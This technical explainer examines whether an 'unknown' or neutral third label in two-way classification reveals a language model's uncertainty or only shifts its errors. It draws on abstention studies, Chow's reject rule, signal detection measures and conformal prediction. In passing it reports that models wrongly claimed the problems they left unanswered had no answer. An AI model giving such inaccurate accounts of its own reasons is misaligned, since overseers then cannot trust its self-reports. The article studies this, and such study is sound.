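# Adding an "uncertain" or neutral option to a two-way classification: does it reveal a model's uncertainty or only move its errors?

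## What a third label can mean

A two-way classifier is a program that assigns each item one of two labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". People who build or test one often add a third label, such as "unknown", "neutral", "tie" or "prefer not to answer", for items that seem to fit neither of the other two. The third label may mark the items on which the program is unsure, or it may do little more than change the kind of mistake the program makes. Experimenters have found support for both views, sometimes in the same data.

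Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To use one as a classifier, a person writes a prompt, the text that the model continues, which states the task, presents the item and lists the permitted answers (the label set). Adding a third label therefore means adding a word to the prompt, without changing the model. A prompt that permits only the two original labels gives the model a forced choice. A model abstains when it picks the third label to avoid committing to either of the others.

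Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, half with the answer "true" and half with the answer "false". In a similar problem, a model might be told that every bird in an aviary wears a ring and that Pip is a bird in the aviary, then asked whether "Pip wears a ring" is true or false. When the models had to choose between true and false, they averaged 79.4% correct. When they could also answer "Unknown", they did so for 34.5% of the same problems and got 59.5% of all the problems right, which leaves about 6% wrong.

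### The basic quantities

The abstention rate is the share of all items that receive the third label, here 34.5%. Coverage is the share that receive one of the two original labels, here 65.5%. Selective accuracy is the share of answered items that the model got right, here 59.5 out of 65.5, or about 91%. Accuracy fell by 20 points over all the problems but rose by about 11 over the answered ones. Ling and colleagues count every "Unknown" on these problems as an error and report the fall. Someone who passes the unanswered items to a human reviewer might prefer to report the rise. The choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a blank.

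Since at least 1970, engineers have studied classifiers that may decline to answer, under the name "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines such a classifier as a function that returns the ordinary prediction unless it rejects that prediction, in which case it returns the empty symbol ∅. A common rule is to abstain when a confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that the answer is right, falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes more errors but leaves more items unanswered, a trade-off that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes as a balance between error rate and reject rate.

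With a language model, the score can be the probability the model gives its chosen label, or a rating it writes when asked how sure it is. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful, because if right answers nearly always score higher than wrong ones, some threshold will separate them, even if the scores are far too high.

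In a system with a written threshold, ∅ means what its designer defined it to mean. A prompt that only lists "Unknown" among the answers gives no such rule, so "Unknown" can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of one word

A third label can mean that the item belongs to a middle class. In natural language inference, a system decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and the label for "neither" is "neutral". *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) pairs the hypothesis that Wales has a large region rich in coal with a premise about newly found deposits of rare-earth elements. The premise does not say where the deposits are, but coal is not a rare-earth element, so the premise has no bearing on the hypothesis wherever they are, and "neutral" is the correct answer. A model that picks "neutral"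 is classifying the item, and it can be as confident, or as wrong, as with any other label.

The item may be ambiguous, meaning that its evidence does not settle the matter or that competent people disagree about it. In another pair from Chen and colleagues, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the accompanying sentence says that "he" did so in 2009. The sentence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant if "he" is someone else. Chen and colleagues used separate labels for "neutral" and "ambiguous" and sorted 1,143 pairs, of which 905 were neutral and 135 ambiguous. Three of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 102 claims and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people can distinguish the two when each has its own label.

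Most datasets use a single neutral label for two different situations. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) call an item a "true neutral" if a reader finds no strong reason for either answer, and a "conflicting neutral" if a reader finds strong reasons for both. Their example of a conflicting neutral is about two people embracing, who face opposite ways in an ordinary hug but the same way if one holds the other from behind. The item comes from a widely used dataset, where it received no final label and was left out of the training material because annotators disagreed too much.

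A model may be uncertain because it lacks the knowledge or skill to answer, or because the question is ambiguous. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked several models "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" This question is clear and has one answer, which a given model may or may not be able to produce. But nobody can answer "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), until the asker says which championship. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from gaps in the model epistemic. The two kinds need different remedies, such as asking for clarification about the championship or using a search engine to find the award winner.

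A model may also decline to answer out of policy or habit. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended responses to 105 statements on subjects such as taxation and gun rights, and sorted the responses into four grades of agreement plus "Prefer Not to Answer". Standard models often avoided taking a side. A model may do this even when it has enough information about gun rights and the statement is clear. Wachter and colleagues also warn against treating a "maybe" in the middle of an agreement scale as an option not to answer, since people who pick the middle can mean several things by it.

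### Why the output does not show which meaning applies

A one-word label doesn't explain why the model chose it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted 16 models' refusals of harmful requests by stated reason: a lack of capability, the provider's rules, the wrongness of the request, or no reason at all. "Unknown" on its own always belongs in the last group.

Asking a model why it abstained is of limited help. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a study of models trained under different penalties for wrong answers, analyzes 44 "I don't know" responses. Of these, 59% cited time or effort, 23% said the problem was too hard, and 14% came after a line of reasoning had reached a dead end. The mix was similar whether the abstention avoided an error or fell on a problem that models under lighter penalties often solved. Ling and colleagues asked their models whether they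 had chosen "Unknown" because they could not solve the problem or because it had no answer. The models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every one of those problems had an answer.

A confidence score does not distinguish these meanings either. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of scoring confidence on five models, using 539 sets of related questions. Each set included a question with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. The models almost never asked for clarification of the vague questions. They picked one interpretation and answered it, and the scores showed less uncertainty there than on clear questions the models got wrong. On questions with several acceptable answers, the scores overstated uncertainty. If a model can name N desert animals and rates them equally, each gets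 a probability of 1/N, so the model looks unsure although any of its answers would be right. A threshold on such a score would tend to withhold these acceptable answers while allowing answers to vague questions.

Some prompts and datasets also mix these meanings. Kumaran and colleagues told their models that "some questions may have NO correct answer" and offered option 5 as the safe choice, although every question had a correct answer among the first four. Option 5 could therefore mean either "none of these is right" or "I cannot tell which is right". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, divides the grounds for abstaining into problems with the query, gaps in the model's knowledge and conflicts with human values. It reasonably leaves out the neutral class, since correctly choosing "neutral" is not abstaining. But in one dataset the survey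 lists, of biomedical questions, "maybe" is the correct answer when the supporting text leaves high uncertainty, so uncertainty is itself a class to predict.

The older engineering vocabulary similarly combines two meanings. Hendrickx and colleagues use "ambiguity rejection" both for cases where two classes really do overlap, which is a property of the items, and for cases where the model is too simple to draw the right boundary between them, which is a fault in the model.

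### Two readings and what they predict

A third label may reveal uncertainty that a forced choice hides. If so, the model should use it mostly on items that it would otherwise get wrong or that people dispute, and should keep using it when the task is reworded but otherwise unchanged. Alternatively, the label may only move errors around. In that case, it should replace right answers as well as wrong ones, become a new kind of wrong answer, or leave the mistakes to whoever handles the unanswered items. Both explanations can be partly true of the same model, so it is more useful to ask how much of its abstention each one accounts for.

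The most direct check is a forced-choice follow-up, which asks again about the abstained items without the third label. On a balanced true-or-false task, a model that was only guessing would score about 50%. Ling and colleagues' models scored about 66%, well below their 79.4% on the whole set, so the problems on which they said "Unknown" were harder on average. Even so, "Unknown" replaced roughly two right answers for every wrong one.

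Another check is selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that a model gets right. If a model abstained at random, its selective accuracy would, on average, equal its accuracy under forced choice. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 63.7% of four-option factual questions correctly when it had to choose. Given the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on 56.6%, for a selective accuracy of 69.1%, about five points higher than random abstention would give. These results are still among the best evidence that the label reflects uncertainty, because confidence scores recorded before the model could abstain predicted which questions it would leave unanswered far better than the questions' difficulty did. The gain is small partly because the model abstained on many questions it would probably have answered correctly. At a confidence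 of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

Some models hardly ever use the label for items that people dispute. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) tested models on classifying software projects and changes to their code. Three models that could choose "unclear" did so for 9%, 2% and 1% of items, and almost never for the items whose reference label was "unclear".

The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. They conclude that the mere presence of an extra option triggers the behaviour. The result could also mean that models treat the option as "uncertain" whatever its name, since one model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues found a clearer effect of wording.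 They told Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold, using the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, where the model should have abstained almost every time, only 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%.

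Whether an abstention counts as a new kind of error depends on what the label means. Ling and colleagues drew their problems from collections in which "Unknown" is sometimes the correct answer because the premises don't settle the question. On 600 problems of that type, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, so they were not choosing it at random. But a model that has learned to use "Unknown" for problems the premises don't settle may also use it in that sense on problems that do have an answer. The label would then be a false claim about the premises rather than an admission of doubt.

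Abstaining can also lead the people who receive the unanswered items to make mistakes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI system offered predictions about three possible causes. For some clinicians, it withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The system was close to an ideal abstainer because the experimenters used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. On the affected decisions, clinicians working without any AI missed 31% of the treatments that patients needed. Clinicians who saw the message missed 42%, about as many as those who saw the wrong predictions (41%). The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such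 a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.

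## When abstaining is the right decision

Abstaining has downsides too. Someone has to review the item, or a question stays unanswered, or the person who takes over makes a mistake, as many clinicians did in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Abstaining is right when these downsides are smaller than the expected harm from answering. C. K. Chow turned this comparison into a rule in 1970, and work on classifiers with a reject option still starts from it.

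### Chow's rule

Suppose that an item belongs to class 1 with probability p and to class 0 with probability 1 − p. A right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. The expected costs of the three choices are:

- label 1: 1 − p
- label 0: p
- abstain: c

Abstaining is cheapest when c is below both p and 1 − p, that is, when

c < p < 1 − c.

If c, the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for an error, is 0.3, the classifier should abstain whenever p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If c is 0.5 or more, it has no reason to abstain, because the better of two labels is wrong at most half the time. The limit is higher with more options. On a four-option question, the best guess may be right only 25% of the time, so abstaining can be worthwhile at any c below 0.75.

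If the probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forced choice gets 25 of every 100 items wrong. With c at 0.3, the rule abstains on 40 of the 100, of which a forced choice would have got 24 right and 16 wrong. That leaves 9 errors among the 60 answers and lowers the total penalty from 25 to 21 (9 for the errors and 12 for the abstentions).

This ideal abstainer gave up more right answers than wrong ones, which was almost inevitable. With two labels, equally bad errors and accurate probabilities, every item on which the rule abstains has between a 50% and a 1 − c chance of being answered correctly. Losing right answers therefore doesn't prove that a model misuses the third label. That depends on how many it loses for each error it avoids, and whether the trade is worthwhile. At the edge of the abstention zone, an item has a probability c of being answered wrongly, so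 avoiding one more error takes about 1/c more abstentions. When c is 0.1, that is about ten abstentions, nine of which replace right answers.

Ling and colleagues' models scored about 66% when asked again about the problems they had marked "Unknown". Abstaining on an item with a 66% chance of a right answer is correct only if c is below 0.34. But the average may combine easier and harder problems. If half of them had an 82% chance of a right answer and the other half 50%, a user with c at 0.25 would want the model to answer the easier half and abstain on the rest. Abstaining on all of them would still give a lower expected penalty than answering all of them, but a higher one than answering only the easier half.

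### When one error is worse than the other

In many two-way tasks, one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a program reads messages to a gas company and uses label 1 for "reports a leak". We assign a loss of 1 to a false positive, which sends an engineer out for nothing, 5 to a false negative, which leaves a leak unattended, and 0.3 to passing the message to a member of staff. If p is the probability that the message reports a leak, label 1 has an expected loss of 1 − p and label 0 has an expected loss of 5p.

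| Probability of a leak | Cost of label 0 | Cost of label 1 | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.30 | label 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | abstain |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | abstain |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | label 1 |

Label 0 is the best choice when 5p is below 0.3, or p is below 0.06. Label 1 is best when 1 − p is below 0.3, or p is above 0.70. In general, if the loss is A for a false positive, B for a false negative and c for abstaining, the classifier should abstain when p is between c/B and 1 − c/A. This interval exists only if c is below AB/(A + B), which is about 0.83 here.

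The program needs 94% confidence to choose "no leak" but only 70% to choose "leak". An instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 80% sure" therefore lets through too many risky "no leak" answers and holds back some "leak" answers that are good enough. With a forced choice, the program should switch from "no leak" to "leak" at p = 1/6, where the expected losses 5p and 1 − p are equal. A message with p = 0.2 then gets the label "leak" although it is 80% likely to be about something else. When abstention is available, that message moves to the third label, which removes a probable false positive that was worth risking under the forced choice.

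The penalty for abstaining can also depend on the truth. If the staff member reads the message an hour later, the delay matters more when gas is escaping. If the penalty for abstaining is still 0.3 when there is no leak but 1 when there is one, the program should choose "leak" from about p = 0.41 instead of 0.70, because waiting is no longer a safe compromise.

Two thresholds may be useful even when both kinds of error are equally bad, because the model only estimates p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a model is overconfident in label 1 but not in label 0, a single threshold accepts too many weak "1" answers, and a higher threshold for that label can reject them. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*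 (2005) connects a generalised form of Chow's rule with a method based on the ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives as the threshold changes.

### Where the cost comes from

Under Chow's rule, the correct abstention rate depends on c, the penalty for abstaining relative to the penalty for an error. In the evenly spread example, the rate is 1 − 2c, which is 80% when c is 0.1 and 20% when c is 0.4. A prompt that lists "Unknown" without stating these penalties leaves c unspecified. Two models with the same knowledge can then behave as if c had different values and abstain at very different rates, and nobody can tell which rate is right until a user states the penalties.

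Users often find it hard to weigh errors against abstentions. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out that the two may come in different units, such as injuries and hours of staff time. A user can instead set a maximum error rate for the answered items and maximize the number of answers, or set a minimum share of items to answer and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues proved that the solutions to both problems have the same form as Chow's and differ only in how they set the cutoff for abstaining. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss for each item, then answers the items whose expected loss is below the cutoff and abstains on those above it.

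A target therefore implies how bad an abstention is relative to an error, even if nobody states it. In the evenly spread example, a user who wants at most 5% errors among the answers needs a cutoff at a 10% risk of error, which leaves only 20% of the items answered. The cutoff is higher than the target because the safer items lower the average risk. That user is behaving as if an abstention were 10% as bad as an error. A user who wants answers to 80% of the items accepts 20% errors among them and is behaving as if an abstention were 40% as bad as an error.

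Franc and colleagues also show that the score used for the cutoff does not have to be a probability, as long as it ranks the items correctly by risk. But if a model writes only "70%", "80%" or "90%", many items may be tied at the cutoff, and the best rule answers a randomly chosen share of them to meet the target.

How much is lost by abstaining also depends on why the model is uncertain. A classifier can output p = 0.5 because the evidence in an item is evenly balanced or because the classifier has no information about the subject, and the third label doesn't distinguish the two cases.

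Suppose each review adds a loss of 0.05, on a scale where a wrong label counts as 1. If the model lacks a fact that the reviewer can look up, and the reviewer then errs 5% of the time, the expected loss from abstaining is 0.10, and the model should abstain at p = 0.5. If the item is as balanced for the reviewer as for the model, the reviewer will be wrong half the time, and the expected loss from abstaining is 0.55, compared with 0.50 from guessing. Sending such an item to a reviewer makes sense only if the reviewer can ask for more evidence or record "ambiguous" as an answer. A single value of c for both kinds of item will be wrong for at least one of them.

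### Ranking items and setting a threshold

A model can abstain badly because it cannot distinguish its likely errors from its likely successes, or because it distinguishes them well but sets its threshold for abstaining in the wrong place. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates these two faults. It describes an observer who reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that must decide when to act.

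For abstention, let the "signal" be that the model's answer would be wrong, and let the response be choosing the third label. The hit rate H is the share of would-be errors on which the model abstains. The false-alarm rate F is the share of would-be right answers on which it abstains. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two standard measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

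criterion: k = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence on would-be errors and on would-be right answers, in units of their spread. A sensitivity of 0 means the model abstains on both at the same rate. The criterion is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two averages, and a positive value means the model is reluctant to abstain. The formulas assume that both groups follow normal curves of equal width, which is only approximately true for real models.

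Two hypothetical models classify the same 1,000 items under forced choice and get the same 800 right and 200 wrong. They also rank the items identically by doubt, with a sensitivity of 1, but Model A abstains at a lower level of doubt than Model B.

| | Would-be errors left blank | Would-be right answers left blank | Abstention rate | Selective accuracy | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 168 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 57% | 93% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
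| Model B | 100 of 200 | 127 of 800 | 23% | 87% | 1.0 | +0.5 |

Model A has higher selective accuracy, but it is no better than Model B at recognising its own mistakes, since moving Model B's threshold would reproduce Model A's results exactly. Which setting is better depends on c, the penalty for a blank. Model A's setting gives the lowest total penalty when c is below 0.20, Model B's does from there to about 0.44, and answering everything does above that. Risk-coverage curves plot the error rate among the answers at every possible threshold, which makes it possible to distinguish a better ranking from a more cautious setting.

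Test designers can also pair items so that a model cannot score high just by using a bold or cautious threshold. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks, on 263 automatically generated pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the model should complete one and stop or ask for clarification on the other. A model that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right, and one that acts at random gets at most 25%, so a higher score requires telling the two versions apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

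Instructions seem to mostly shift the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as signals and refusals as responses, and compares models under different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message). The prompts changed the models' readiness to refuse more than their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The calculation adds half a response to each count because a model that refused every unsafe request would otherwise have infinite sensitivity. Refusing a request or stopping a task differs from choosing a third label in a classification, so these studies are better evidence for the method than for how any particular "Unknown" option will behave. Still, the system prompt result suggests that rewording the option may change how often a model abstains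 without improving its choice of which items to abstain on.

Other researchers measure how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-d′, which is designed to be independent of a model's general tendency to report high or low confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a related measure of how much information a model's confidence carries about whether it is right. Models that scored higher on this measure gained more accuracy when they answered only half of the questions (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order). Their final accuracy still depended mostly on their initial accuracy. A weak model with informative confidence ratings can therefore gain a lot from abstaining and still make more errors than a strong model that gains little.

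### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from labelled examples instead of from penalties for errors and abstentions, and it outputs a set of labels. With two classes, the set can be {0}, {1}, {0,1} or empty. The set {0,1} works as a third label because it rules out neither answer.

One common version takes 99 labelled items that the classifier did not see in training and scores each item as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label. It uses the 90th lowest score as its cutoff, q. For a new item, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.65, the minimum probability is 0.35, so an item with p = 0.9 gets {1} and an item with p = 0.5 gets {0,1}. This cutoff has the same effect as Chow's rule with c = 0.35, but it is calculated from the labelled items rather than from a stated cost.

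If the new item comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor classifier will usually need more two-label sets to meet it.

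If the classifier is very accurate, q may fall below 0.5. With q at 0.3, the system keeps only labels with a probability of at least 0.7, so an item with p = 0.6 gets an empty set. An empty set always counts as a miss, though it can resemble an abstention, because it doesn't contain the true label.

Writers on conformal prediction call the 90% "coverage", which is different from the share of items that receive a single label. Single-label answers can be wrong much more often than the 10% a user might expect from seeing "90% guaranteed" beside the answer {1}. Suppose the system gives {0,1} to 60% of items and a single label to the other 40%, with no empty sets. The two-label sets always contain the truth, so every miss falls on a single-label answer. A 10% miss rate over all items then means 10 errors in every 40 single-label answers, or 25%.

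A system could meet the guarantee without using any information about the items, by giving {0,1} to 80% of them and a random label to the rest. Half of the random labels would be wrong, or 10% of all items. The guarantee can also hold on average but fail for one class. If 90% of items belong to class 0, a system that always answers {0} is right 90% of the time but wrong about every item in class 1. Setting a separate cutoff for each class fixes that imbalance, but the single-label answers can still be wrong more often than the stated rate. Limiting errors among those answers requires a maximum error rate that applies only to them, which Franc and colleagues analyse.

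### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal

At best, a threshold accepts all of a classifier's right answers before any of its wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this perfect ordering as a benchmark and calls the shortfall from it the selective-classification gap. If the classifier's accuracy on all items is a, perfect ordering gives a selective accuracy of 100% at any coverage up to a, and a divided by the coverage at any higher coverage.

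Earlier results give a sense of the gap's size. Ling and colleagues' models, and GPT-4o in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, answered a smaller share of the questions when they could abstain than they got right under forced choice. With perfect ordering, every answer would therefore have been right. Their selective accuracies were about 91% and 69%, which leaves gaps of roughly 9 and 31 points.

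Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + miscellaneous error.

Bayes noise is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. In the evenly spread example above, Chow's rule answered 60% of the items and got 85% of those right, while perfect ordering would have reached 100%. The 15-point gap is all Bayes noise, because the rule already ranked the items by their true probabilities. No abstention method could close the gap without new information about the items.

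Approximation error arises when a classifier is too simple or too poorly fitted to give the best available answer. For example, a straight line cannot separate two interlocking crescents of points. Rabanser and Papernot's formula for this term equals zero whenever the classifier picks label 1, even wrongly, so their description in words is more reliable. Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the confidence score puts risky items ahead of safer ones. Statistical noise comes from measuring performance on a limited number of items, and it halves when the number of items quadruples. The miscellaneous term covers both imperfect training and differences between the test items and the training material. The sum is an upper limit on the gap, not an exact breakdown of it. The terms can overlap, since a larger model often improves both predictions and their ranking.

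To examine the terms separately, Rabanser and Papernot varied the noise in artificial data, the size of the classifier and the difference between training and test data. More noise lowered selective accuracy across the range of coverage, and larger image classifiers came closer to perfect ordering. The gap widened on corrupted images and on tissue scans from a hospital system absent from training. Anyone who relies on abstention to catch unfamiliar cases may therefore find that the confidence score stops working on them.

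They also ran a small test on two versions of Google's Gemma 3 language model, using the probability of the first token of the answer as the confidence score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the larger version answered 74.5% of questions correctly and the smaller one 59.6%. The area between the actual and ideal curves, which is zero for perfect ordering, was 0.082 for the larger version and 0.107 for the smaller. For the smaller version, this area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to Bayes noise, but they chose the quarters by how much people and language models agreed. Some of the "noisiest" questions may have clear answers that are hard for models, so the split does not separate ambiguous questions from difficult ones.

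### Why recalibration helps so little

Engineers often recalibrate bad confidence scores, but recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change selective accuracy at a given coverage. Suppose a model gives five answers scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and a check against known answers shows that the scores should be 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. The new scores are more accurate, but they rank the answers in the same order. A user who wants the best three answers gets the same three before and after recalibration, with the same errors.

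Recalibration does matter to a user who applies Chow's rule directly. If c is 0.25, the user should accept answers with a confidence above 0.75. All five answers exceed that threshold with the original scores, but only two do with the corrected scores. Calibration helps the user choose the right point on the trade-off between errors and blanks (the criterion, in signal detection terms), but it does not improve the trade-off itself (the sensitivity).

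The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for the labels by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two labels, the confidence becomes 1/(1 + e^(−D/T)), where D is the difference between the two raw scores. A larger D gives a higher confidence at any T, so changing T cannot change how items rank by confidence. With three labels, the ranking occasionally changes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one item has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the first item has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3 the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. Temperature scaling could therefore reorder some items for a classifier that treats "Unknown" as a third label, but only if their raw scores differ in an unusual way.

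In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Papernotes' *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a summary of the paper, gives the figures for the smallest network. The average difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.142 to 0.008, while the area of the gap fell only from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the area to 0.065. The networks make different mistakes, so their disagreement identifies risky items that a single network's confidence misses. Some recalibration methods make the ordering of items worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every item within a range of scores the same new score, which removes the order inside that range.

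To test whether a better ranking is possible, an engineer can train a second, smaller model on the classifier's internal representation of each item to predict which answers will be wrong. If this model predicts the errors better than the classifier's confidence score does, the classifier contains information that the score leaves out. Rabanser and Papernot found little room for improvement on CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, but a good deal on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. The averaged networks had the least room for improvement.

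The benchmark counts all errors equally, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that unequal costs would need a different benchmark. In the gas company's case, labelling a message with p = 0.10 "no leak" has a 90% chance of being correct, and labelling a message with p = 0.75 "leak" has a 75% chance. A program that ranked messages perfectly by accuracy would therefore answer the "no leak" message first. But the expected cost of answering is 0.50 for that message and 0.25 for the other. Passing a message to staff costs 0.30, so the program should leave only the "no leak" message unanswered.

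## How to score a classifier that may abstain

The reported accuracy of a classifier with a third label depends heavily on how researchers count the abstentions. In an invented example, System A must choose between two labels for each of 100 items, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. System B is the same classifier with a third label. It gets 54 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 40. When forced to choose on those 40, it gets 26 right and 14 wrong.

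### Three ways to count an abstention

| An abstention... | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts as wrong | 80% | 54% | A |
| drops out of the count | 80% | 90% | B |
| earns half credit | 80% | 74% | A |

If abstentions count as wrong, adding a third label to a classifier can never raise its score. Dropping abstentions can reward them too much, because B could score 100% by answering one easy item and abstaining on the other 99. This method is equivalent to giving each abstention 0.9 of a right answer, which is B's accuracy on the items it answered. Half credit gives each abstention the expected score of a coin toss between the two labels, but B would have got 65% of its abstained items right, so it loses points under this method too. The two systems tie when an abstention earns 0.65 of a right answer.

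### Do the abstentions fall on errors?

A better test of the third label is the share of abstentions that replaced errors. For B, that share is 35% (14 of 40). Abstaining at random would give an expected share of 20%, the error rate on the whole set, and abstaining on all 20 errors would give 50%, the maximum possible with 40 abstentions. B is halfway between the two. Random abstention would replace 14 or more errors only about 3 times in 1,000, so B's third label carries information about its mistakes, although most of its abstentions replaced right answers.

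The share of errors among the abstentions also determines when the label is worth having. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c, A's total penalty is 20 and B's is 6 + 40c. B's is lower when c is below that share, which is 14/40, or 0.35. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proves a general version of this result, which compares any two abstention rates for one classifier. The break-even penalty applies to all 40 abstentions together, whereas Chow's rule compares penalties item by item.

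Some comparisons don't depend on c. Condessa and colleagues list three cases, assuming that an abstention is never worse than an error. If two versions of a classifier abstain equally often, the one with more right answers is better. If they give equally many right answers, the one with fewer wrong answers is better. If they give equally many wrong answers, the one that abstains less is better. A and B fit none of these cases, so ranking them requires a view on c.

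The test also works on published results. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain, its errors fell by about 40% of the number of abstentions. If its other answers stayed the same, about 40% of its abstentions replaced errors, compared with 36% for random abstention and a maximum of 64%. That is slightly better than chance, and it makes the option worthwhile only if an abstention is less than 0.40 times as bad as an error. The 40% is approximate because, when GPT-4o could abstain, its original choice remained its preferred answer other than abstaining in only 82% of cases.

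In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the abstention method BALToR raised accuracy on one dataset from 67.9% to 70.6% by abstaining on 30% of the items. These figures imply that about 38% of the items it left out would have been errors, compared with 32% if it had abstained at random.

### Why "unknown" cannot be calibrated

Readers can check a stated probability against what happens, but "unknown" doesn't give one. B would have been right on 65% of the items it abstained on, but the label would have been just as appropriate at 50% or 79%.

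A label also hides differences that a probability would show. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. "No cancer" is probably the right answer, but a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might choose different care. The doctor couldn't learn that figure from the label or from an abstention.

A user can set the threshold by telling B to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If B follows the instruction, its forced-choice accuracy should be below 75% on the items it abstains on and at least 75% on the items it answers. B scores 65% and 90%, so it passes both checks. A system that abstained at random would score about 80% on both groups and fail the check on abstained items. If the threshold were 85%, it would pass that check but fail the one on answered items, so a tester needs both figures.

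B could pass even if it misapplied the threshold to some items, because the 65% average may include items that B should have answered. A tester with a separate confidence score could group the abstentions by that score to find those items.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold, t, in the prompt, with a scoring rule to match: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. A model that answers or abstains correctly at every threshold has what the paper calls "behavioral calibration." With t at 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so A scores 80 − 60 = 20 and B scores 54 − 18 = 36. With t at 0.5, an error loses 1 point, so A leads by 60 to 48 unless B abstains less at the lower threshold.

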